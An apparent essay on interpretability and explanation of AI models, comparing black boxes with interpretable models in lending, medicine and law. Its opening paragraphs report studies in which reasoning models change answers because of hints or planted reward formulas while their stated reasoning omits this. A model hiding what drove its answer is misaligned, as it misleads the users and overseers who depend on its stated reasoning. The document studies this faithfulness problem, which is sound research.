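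*Lie to Me* (2026) tests whether the text mentions something that changed the answer. The study covers twelve reasoning models with between 7 billion and 685 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. It adds one of six types of hint to a question and counts the model as influenced if its answer shifts to the one hinted at. The faithfulness rate is then

$$\frac{\text{influenced responses whose reasoning acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all influenced responses}}.$$

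Suppose the hint changes 200 answers out of 1,000 and the reasoning acknowledges it in 120 of those cases, a rate of 60 percent. In the other 80 cases, a user would read an argument that leaves out what changed the answer. The researchers find the influenced cases by comparing answers with and without the hint, much as a tester changes an applicant's income and reruns $f$, so they don't have to ask the model what influenced it.

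Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, and it always gave one. When they added to its instructions a formula that rewarded even numbers, it almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The faithfulness rate on that one prompt would be zero, but the behaviour was brittle, so the figure is weak evidence about other prompts.

Even if a model acknowledged hints at a high rate, its stated reasoning might still be unfaithful. It might acknowledge a hint while claiming to have ignored it, and the experimenter's hint is only one of the things that could have influenced the answer. Longer reasoning is no reassurance either, since *Lie to Me* cites an earlier finding that unfaithful reasoning tends to be longer than faithful reasoning.

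### Replacement models

A different approach is to build a surrogate for the model's internal workings, as Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) did at Anthropic in *Circuit Tracing*. Single neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a "cross-layer transcoder", which imitates the outputs of the blocks of neurons using millions of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of the features correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas or numbers ending in 6. Substituting the transcoder for the neurons gives a replacement model.

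For a small model with 18 layers, the best replacement model chose the same next token as the original on 50 percent of the test prompts and a different one on the rest. The researchers excluded the easiest cases by using only prompts where the original was right but less than 80 percent confident. Matching the original half the time is also harder here than it would be for a loan model, because there are thousands of possible tokens and only two loan decisions.

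To study a single prompt, researchers use a local replacement model. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* explains that this version adds the transcoder's errors back in, which preserves the neurons' original outputs. The replacement then matches the original model perfectly, but only because the researchers have corrected every difference, so the match is not evidence that the explanation is faithful.

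The error terms contain whatever the transcoder failed to capture. In a diagram of the computation, they are nodes that affect other nodes but have no causes of their own. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled capital letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, and the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused. The method also leaves out how the model selects which earlier words to attend to. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the diagram showed the model picking the letter next to the right answer but not how it identified 1945 as right.

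Because the surrogate might work differently from the original model, the researchers test the explanation drawn from it by intervening on the original. Šekrst and Geld describe a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The diagram showed a "Texas" feature becoming active before the answer "Austin". When researchers replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Because the original model produced that answer, the test would probably have exposed a badly mistaken explanation, even though the features came from the transcoder.

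Other interventions gave less consistent results. The model normally outputs 95 for 36 + 59. Suppressing the features for "ends in 6" changed the output to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 in the last column. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have produced 92, but the output was 91.

Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence that the diagrams predicted between many pairs of features with the measured effect, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after an intervention but got much worse over later layers. The researchers admit that their tests were coarse. They usually changed several features at once and reported the layers where the effect was largest.

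A transcoder can match a model's behaviour while misdescribing its steps. *Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits*, a LessWrong post, shows this in a small logical model whose workings are known. The transcoder replaced a multi-step computation with a sum of single steps that gave the same results. The penalty that keeps most features inactive can favour this, because the shorter version needs fewer features. Ameisen and colleagues mention a possible case in their own work, where "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features that reinforce each other over several layers disappear from the diagrams.

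These interventions count against premise 3, as does rerunning the loan model with a different income. But they take a great deal of human effort for each diagram, as Šekrst and Geld note, while people use a deployed model billions of times a day. An autoencoder can describe any activation immediately, but its score is much weaker evidence that the description is true.

### Language models built to be readable

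According to the regress argument, the way to avoid these problems is to use an interpretable model. Among language models, the weight-sparse transformer may come closest. A transformer is the standard design for language models, and its weights are the numbers that connect its parts. In a weight-sparse transformer, training forces most of the weights to zero, so each part has few connections for a person to trace.

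*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) compared a weight-sparse transformer with an ordinary one that predicted text about equally well. For a set of simple tasks, the researchers removed every part of each model that the tasks didn't require. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller in the sparse model. Deleting only the circuit from the sparse model severely damaged its performance, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

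*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) went further and found that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights could be interpreted one at a time, far more than in ordinary models. It describes the sparse models as retaining "some language modeling capability". The scale is small, since Pythia-70m, one of the ordinary models used for comparison, has 70 million parameters, while the largest model in *Lie to Me* has nearly 10,000 times as many.

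A model with readable weights can still be too large for a person to read. At five seconds per term, Caruana's readmission model takes six hours to read. At the same rate, a person would need 58 days to work through a sparse model with a million remaining weights for a single token, so the researchers extract circuits. They do this with a separate procedure after training, which makes the circuit a post hoc explanation. The circuit is small and supported by a good test, but somebody still has to justify believing it, which premise 4 was supposed to make unnecessary.

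The sparse models can also serve as surrogates for ordinary ones. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes "bridges" that translate between the activations of a sparse model and an existing ordinary model. This raises the same doubt as replacement models do, because an explanation of the ordinary model would depend on how well the bridges work.

Dingeto makes a more modest change, training a model so that simple probes can extract certain facts from its activations. In one version, tested on the 160-million-parameter model Pythia-160M, the loss in predictive performance was too small to distinguish from zero. Separately trained probes could then sort a verbaliser's true claims from its false ones much more reliably. However, this works only for facts chosen in advance. If a hospital's model learned something like the asthma rule, the probes would not help unless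 the designers had thought of asthma.

So premise 4 may be true of every short rule list and still not help anyone choose between language models, because nobody has built one that a person can read as a judge reads three rules. At most, the argument could count against relying on the explanations, or against using a language model for the job at all. A bank that wants to predict repayment can do without a language model, since it can fit a rule list to its own records. A hospital that wants a summary of a patient's notes has no rule list to use instead, so it would have to ask a doctor to write the summary.

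## Whether the argument favours deploying interpretable models

The conclusion of the regress argument is that a bank predicting repayment should deploy a rule list rather than a black box, but the premises concern only how well the bank can justify the reasons it gives. The conclusion also depends on assuming that the decision requires reasons, that somebody can build an interpretable model accurate enough to compete with the black box, and that people who read the model's reasons use them well. If any of these assumptions is false, the bank could accept every premise and still sensibly choose the black box.

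### The supposed cost in accuracy

Many researchers believe that models lose accuracy as they become easier to understand. In 2016 DARPA, the US defence research agency, illustrated this belief with a chart that Rudin calls fictional because it wasn't based on data and its axes have no units. She argues that this trade-off often doesn't exist for tables of data with meaningful columns, such as age or income. Once analysts have prepared such data properly, logistic regression and rule lists often predict about as well as neural networks.

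Her best-known example is a list of three rules for predicting arrest. On the Broward County data, its rates of true and false positives and negatives are similar to those of COMPAS, which needs more than 130 entries and an expensive licence. This is a good reason not to buy COMPAS, but it is weaker evidence that simple models can match complicated ones, because COMPAS isn't a complicated model. Experts designed it by hand, and it is apparently a black box only because its owner keeps it secret. A neural network might still outperform both COMPAS and the rule list.

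Rudin cites two studies in which standard machine-learning methods and interpretable ones predicted reoffending about equally well, across many definitions of reoffending and types of crime. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models did just as well as black boxes on the data. Her team entered an interpretable additive model, like the one Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia, and won a prize that the organisers had not designed for such models.

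Comparisons on a fixed dataset may also underestimate interpretable models. Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that included free-text repair tickets and accounts of cables from the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 percent. The team gained much more by using the results to find and correct faults in the data. This process produced their most accurate models, which were short. A sceptic could reply that the team might then have trained a black box on the corrected data, so the project is clearer evidence for using a readable model during development than for deploying one.

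There are also theoretical arguments on both sides. *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”* (Babic and Cohen, 2023) describes an argument by Dziugaite and colleagues for a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Interpretable models are a subset of all possible models, so the best interpretable model can't be more accurate than the best model overall. This is true, but it doesn't establish how large the difference is, and the difference may be zero.

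Rudin argues from the Rashomon effect that the accuracy lost by using an interpretable model will often be small. When a dataset is limited, many quite different models may come close to the best accuracy. If this set is large and varied, it probably includes some models that a simple model can approximate, and so it probably includes a simple model too. She presents this as a reason to expect accurate interpretable models in many fields, not as a proof that one exists for any given problem. If only a few complicated models can capture a subtle pattern, the set may contain no interpretable model.

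Images are a harder case because individual pixels mean nothing to a reader. Rudin describes a network that classifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of its training photographs, such as the head or throat of a clay-colored sparrow. It adds up the weighted similarities to reach its answer. Such networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks they are based on. A user can see which parts the network compared, but she may not be able to tell why two parts counted as similar, because the network also learned how to measure similarity.

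Rudin has never found a high-stakes problem that required a completely black-box model, though she accepts that some may exist. She also admits that interpretable models take more work, because finding the best short rule list is a hard computational problem and many organisations employ nobody trained to do it. Her comparisons date from 2018 or earlier, so a bank choosing a model today would have to run its own. Language models can't be compared this way because nobody has an interpretable alternative to them.

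### London's case for accuracy

Even if the black box is more accurate, the bank or hospital may need reasons badly enough to accept more errors. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that hospitals should usually prefer accuracy. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. London thinks patients care more about whether a treatment works than about whether their doctor can say why. He considers a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless there is some assurance that patients will gain something in return for the lost accuracy.

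Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, reply that patients may well gain something. They argue that a correct prediction helps a patient only if somebody responds to it well. Doctors may ignore the prediction or misread the probability, and insurers may refuse to pay for the recommended care. They also note that there was little evidence that even the most accurate medical systems had improved patients' health.

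This weakens the comparison with aspirin. Doctors who give aspirin for a headache can see whether the headache goes away, whereas a record of correct diagnoses doesn't show whether patients did better because of them. *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021) adds that aspirin works the same way every year, while many algorithms change as they receive new data, and that people decide how an algorithm works, while the way aspirin works is a fact of nature. A hospital can't choose an aspirin with a more intelligible mechanism, but it may be able to choose a more intelligible model.

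Hatherley and colleagues then give two reasons why a less accurate model might serve patients better. The first is that accuracy isn't always what doctors want from a system. In a study they cite, some pathologists wanted the software only to point out suspicious areas of an image, which they would then judge for themselves. For that job, being able to tell why the software marked an area might matter more than the software's accuracy.

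The other is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a system's advice even after seeing it perform well. This is most common among people who are experts themselves, who have seen the system make a mistake, or who find it opaque. A black box has no benefit if doctors ignore it. Hatherley and colleagues conclude that designers have reason to provide the interpretable systems doctors prefer, even if that preference is a prejudice.

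This conclusion depends on what doctors will accept, not on what they are justified in believing. If a fluent but unfaithful explanation made doctors equally willing to use the black box, algorithm aversion would give designers the same reason to supply that explanation. Hatherley and colleagues reject post hoc explanations, but for other reasons, such as doubt about whether an explanation matches the model. Their argument from aversion supports interpretable models only if readable reasons lead doctors to follow good advice more often without also leading them to follow bad advice.

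London's claim is also closer to theirs than it may seem. He objects to giving up accuracy without a compensating benefit, and they name benefits that might compensate. Neither side holds that accuracy or interpretability should always take priority, and they could settle many cases by trying both models and comparing patient outcomes.

### From justified belief to justified action

Durán and Jongsma argue that a doctor can be justified in believing the output of a reliable black box, but they accept that this alone doesn't justify acting on it. Véliz and colleagues develop this point in their reply. An algorithm's diagnosis may justify a doctor in believing that her patient has cancer, but whether she should give the patient chemotherapy depends partly on moral considerations.

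The two questions are hard to separate when the algorithm recommends a treatment. Suppose a model recommends the stronger of two courses of chemotherapy because it extends life by four months on average, although it causes much more pain. The model may be very reliable at finding the treatment that maximises survival, but a patient who would rather have a shorter, more comfortable life has good reason to refuse. Véliz and colleagues worry that with a black box, neither doctor nor patient could discover that somebody had built in this judgement about pain and longevity. They think this could undermine the patient's autonomy and informed consent.

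An interpretable model would help if one of its rules read "recommend the stronger course if it adds at least three months", because the patient could then object to the three-month threshold. But the hospital could also help her while keeping the black box, by finding out from the developers what they trained it to maximise and telling her. She could understand that objective without understanding the model's computation. She most needs the predicted survival and side effects of each course, so that she can weigh them herself, and a black box can predict these too.

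The gap between belief and action shows that some decisions require more than a reliable output, but not that they always require the model's reasons. A defendant who disputes his risk score needs to know what information the model used, because he may want to correct it. But a radiologist who uses software only to decide which scans to read first may need no reasons if she reads every scan in time.

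Véliz and colleagues also describe how a justified belief can go out of date. In their example, patients from one postal district often have severe cancer because of a toxic factory, and a model learns to diagnose severe cancer whenever a scan from that district is unclear. Five years later the factory has closed and the extra risk has disappeared, but the model still overestimates how serious these patients' cancers are. Some of them have surgery they don't need, and nobody notices, because once a tumour has been removed it is hard to tell whether it would ever have caused harm. Véliz and colleagues think that only a randomised trial could reveal the overtreatment. That seems too strong if the model is readable, since a doctor who saw the district in a rule and knew about the factory could raise the alarm without a trial. She would still need evidence of how many operations were unnecessary.

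### What people do with readable reasons

All these benefits require people to understand a readable model and notice when it goes wrong. John-Mathews (2021), in *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI*, tested understanding by asking 400 adults in France to imagine that an algorithm had refused them a loan of 1,500 euros. A quarter received no explanation. Another quarter saw an interpretable model, which added up points for six facts about the applicant and compared the total with a threshold. The other half saw post hoc explanations of a neural network. These were split equally between Shapley values, which SHAP calculates to show how much each input contributed to the model's output, and counterfactuals, which stated what loan amount or duration would have led to approval. The two models were about equally accurate, with an AUC of 0.8.

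Participants then answered three pairs of questions that had correct answers. The table gives the average number of correct answers in each pair, out of 2.

| What participants saw | Which facts counted for or against them | How to change the application | What other changes would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 1.06 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Points system | 1.36 | 1.36 | 1.22 |
| Shapley values | 1.52 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
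| Counterfactuals | 1.16 | 1.05 | 0.56 |

People who saw Shapley values were best at saying which facts had counted against them. They were hardly better than people with no explanation at saying how to get the loan, though they felt more confident that they could. Counterfactuals helped people with that task but seem to have made them worse at predicting the effect of other changes, perhaps because the counterfactuals drew attention to only two of the six facts. People who saw the points system did well on all three tasks. John-Mathews calls these results preliminary, and they concern one type of loan and one refused application.

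One correct answer was that applicants could improve their chances by asking for 3,500 euros instead of 1,000. Most people would guess that a smaller loan is easier to get, which may be why participants without an explanation scored so badly. The points system apparently taught participants how the model treated loan size, which supports the faithfulness claim. However, nobody asked them whether this was a sensible way to lend money. A loan officer who learned the same rule and applied it without question would understand the model perfectly but might still approve the wrong loans.

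Experiments on catching errors are less encouraging. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. People who could see the workings of a short model predicted its outputs better, but were not reliably better at catching its errors. The participants were not property experts, and a specialist might do better, as the doctors did when they recognised what was wrong with the asthma rule. But those doctors examined the model before anyone used it and had time to discuss what they found. Someone who has to approve dozens of predictions a day is in a position more like the participants'.

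In one study, 457 clinicians diagnosed patients with help from a black-box AI system, which the researchers had deliberately biased for some cases. The biased system's errors made the clinicians less accurate, and adding explanations did not solve the problem. These explanations were post hoc, so the study doesn't show how clinicians would have coped with a biased interpretable model. But it is evidence against the idea that hospitals can make a flawed black box safe by attaching explanations to it.

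Véliz and colleagues also warn of automation complacency, the tendency to overestimate how reliable a system is. They suggest that a transparent model might offer some protection, because a doctor who can retrace a recommendation is easier to hold accountable for following it. They present this as a hypothesis to test in experiments, and the apartment study gives some reason to doubt it.

Researchers also have to be careful about what they count as a failure. Jessica, a contributor to a statistics blog, points out that studies often define good use of AI as agreeing with it when it is right and disagreeing when it is wrong. Suppose a doctor correctly judges that a system is more likely to be right than she is, and follows it. If the system is wrong this time, researchers using this definition would conclude that she relied on it too much, although she made the best decision she could with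 the information she had. To show that readable reasons would have helped, researchers need evidence that the reasons contained a sign of the error that she could have recognised.

### Counting the errors

A made-up case shows how much the reasons would have to help. Suppose that in every 1,000 decisions a black box makes 120 errors and an interpretable model makes 140. Staff accept the black box's outputs as they are, but they review the interpretable model's reasons and overrule it when they disagree. If they correct $c$ of its errors and introduce $b$ new ones by overruling correct outputs, the final number of errors is

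$$140 - c + b.$$

This is lower than 120 only if $c - b$ is at least 21. Because there are 860 correct outputs and only 140 errors, even a slight tendency to overrule correct outputs adds many errors.

| Correct outputs overruled | New errors | Errors they must catch | Share of the 140 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 21 | 15% |
| 1% | 9 | 30 | 21% |
| 5% | 43 | 64 | 46% |
| 10% | 86 | 107 | 76% |

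Reviewers who overrule 14 percent of the correct outputs can't win even if they catch every error. Reviewers who know something the model doesn't, such as the circumstances of a crime, might meet the conditions in the first or second row. Reviewers who perform like the participants in the apartment study might not meet the conditions in any row.

The comparison changes if staff review the black box as well. They don't need its reasons to notice that it has approved a loan for somebody who has just lost her job. If this review removes 10 more errors than it adds, the black box's errors fall to 110, and the interpretable model's reviewers need a net reduction of 31 errors. But if staff see unfaithful explanations of the black box and overrule it for bad reasons, its errors might rise to 125, and a net reduction of 16 would be enough.

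Algorithm aversion can affect which model leads to fewer errors, even if nobody examines the model's reasons. Suppose that doctors working alone would make 200 errors per 1,000 decisions, the black box would make 120, and the interpretable model would make 140. The doctors follow the black box in half of all cases and the interpretable model in nine-tenths, and whether they follow a model is unrelated to whether it is right. They then make 160 errors with the black box and 146 with the interpretable model. Hatherley and colleagues have this kind of case in mind, but the hospital could do better by persuading its doctors to follow the black box every time, which would reduce the errors to 120.

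Correcting the model is usually more efficient than correcting its outputs one at a time. If an expert finds a bad rule that causes 40 of the 140 errors and replaces it with one that causes only 15, the total falls to 115 without anyone having to catch errors during a busy day. Rudin's team improved its predictions for the electrical grid this way, and it is probably the most realistic way for an interpretable model to overcome a deficit of 20 errors. An expert can also prevent some harm that the error count doesn't include, such as the harm from acting on the asthma rule.

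The totals also treat all errors as equally bad. In an invented example, Babic and Cohen compare two models that decide which of 150 applicants to admit to a law school. A linear model makes 9 errors, wrongly admitting 8 applicants and wrongly rejecting 1. A neural network makes 6, wrongly admitting 4 and wrongly rejecting 2. If a wrongful rejection is more than four times as bad as a wrongful admission, the linear model is the better choice. The school can work this out by testing both models, without understanding how either one works.

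### When the person is owed the true reason

The calculation so far includes only the errors that giving reasons prevents. But the bank may owe a refused applicant the true reason even if telling her prevents no errors. Babic and Cohen argue that people want explanations partly so that they can plan. A rejected law school applicant wants to know whether to retake the admissions test or improve her grades. If the school publishes its rule, for example that her test score divided by 100 and her grade average divided by 2 must add up to more than 3.5, she can calculate what she needs.

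Babic and Cohen contrast this with a linear approximation of the neural network. For an applicant with a test score of 175, a grade average of about 3.0 is enough according to the approximation, but the network requires 3.4. The example is a little unfair, since they fitted the approximation to applicants with scores near 165, and LIME would fit a new one for her. They reply that fitting a new one makes matters worse, because applicants who compare their explanations will find that the school has given them conflicting rules. But the rules conflict only if the school presents each one as its general policy. Two local approximations of a curved boundary can have different slopes and both be correct near their own applicants. The objection is stronger when nobody has told the applicant the range of scores over which her approximation holds.

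The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has argued that a decision needs a legitimate justification, which doesn't have to be the reason that produced it. On this view, a bank could tell an applicant that her income was too low as long as that was true and would have been a fair ground for refusing her. Babic and Cohen object that such a reason can hide discrimination. They imagine a judge who gives Black defendants longer sentences and always cites their lack of remorse, but never applies that standard to white defendants. The judge gives an acceptable reason for each sentence, and only someone who compares many cases could discover that it wasn't the real one.

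They admit that appeals courts accept such reasons from judges, but they think this is because judges may not know their own motives, and nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. A bank can choose a model whose reasons are available, so this excuse doesn't apply. The reply also works against other defences of black boxes that rely on the opacity of human minds, but it applies only where an adequate interpretable model exists. Babic and Cohen seem to have softened their position, because they ask only for a justification in their later paper with Savulescu.

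If the bank does owe applicants the true reason, false explanations also count as failures. Suppose it refuses 300 of its 1,000 applicants and its explanation method gives the true reason 90 percent of the time. With the black box, the bank makes 20 fewer wrong decisions than with the interpretable model but gives 30 people a false reason. We can't tell from these numbers alone which is worse. Someone who would have repaid her loan may care most about the decision, but someone whom either model would refuse will get only a reason, so she may care most about whether it is true.

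European law gives some applicants a right of this kind. In case C-203/22, which the EU Court of Justice decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that EU data protection law entitled her to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the assessor had actually applied to her data. She has to be able to understand the explanation, so a complicated formula would not be enough. It might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different.

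The word "actually" suggests that a plausible substitute reason of the kind Hadfield defends would not satisfy the court. Yet the ruling doesn't require an interpretable model. A company can rerun its black box on different data to find out how the result would have changed, as the tester did with the loan model $f$, without using a surrogate. An interpretable model also doesn't automatically satisfy the ruling. A bank could explain a decision by reading out one of three rules, but a list of 4,456 terms would be no more useful to most customers than the complicated formula.

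A company that has to explain a decision can still choose which true statements to make. In a 2023 talk that Jessica reported, the computer scientist Ulrike von Luxburg argued that a lender has little incentive to reveal why it refused somebody, since applicants might then change just enough to get approved. Because explanation methods disagree, the lender can choose one that hides the reason. She thinks laws guaranteeing a right to explanation don't address this problem. The Court of Justice provided a partial check by requiring a company that claims an explanation would reveal trade secrets to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the customer may see. Officials with access to the model can test an explanation, which customers can't do themselves.

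Legislators could go further and regulate the choice of model. For certain high-stakes decisions, Rudin suggests banning any black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. That would rule out COMPAS if the three-rule list performs as well, but would allow the black box with 120 errors if the best interpretable model makes 140. Babic and Cohen would not ban black boxes in general, partly because they fear a ban would hold back innovation. They propose that organisations use an interpretable model unless there is evidence that an opaque one would be more suitable. For organ allocation and criminal justice, they would go further than Rudin's ban and accept "a little (or perhaps even a lot)" less accuracy in exchange for visible reasons.

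Rudin also makes a milder proposal, that organisations introducing a black box should have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. This would show a regulator whether an interpretable model makes more errors, though not how many extra errors are worth accepting to get the true reason for a decision.
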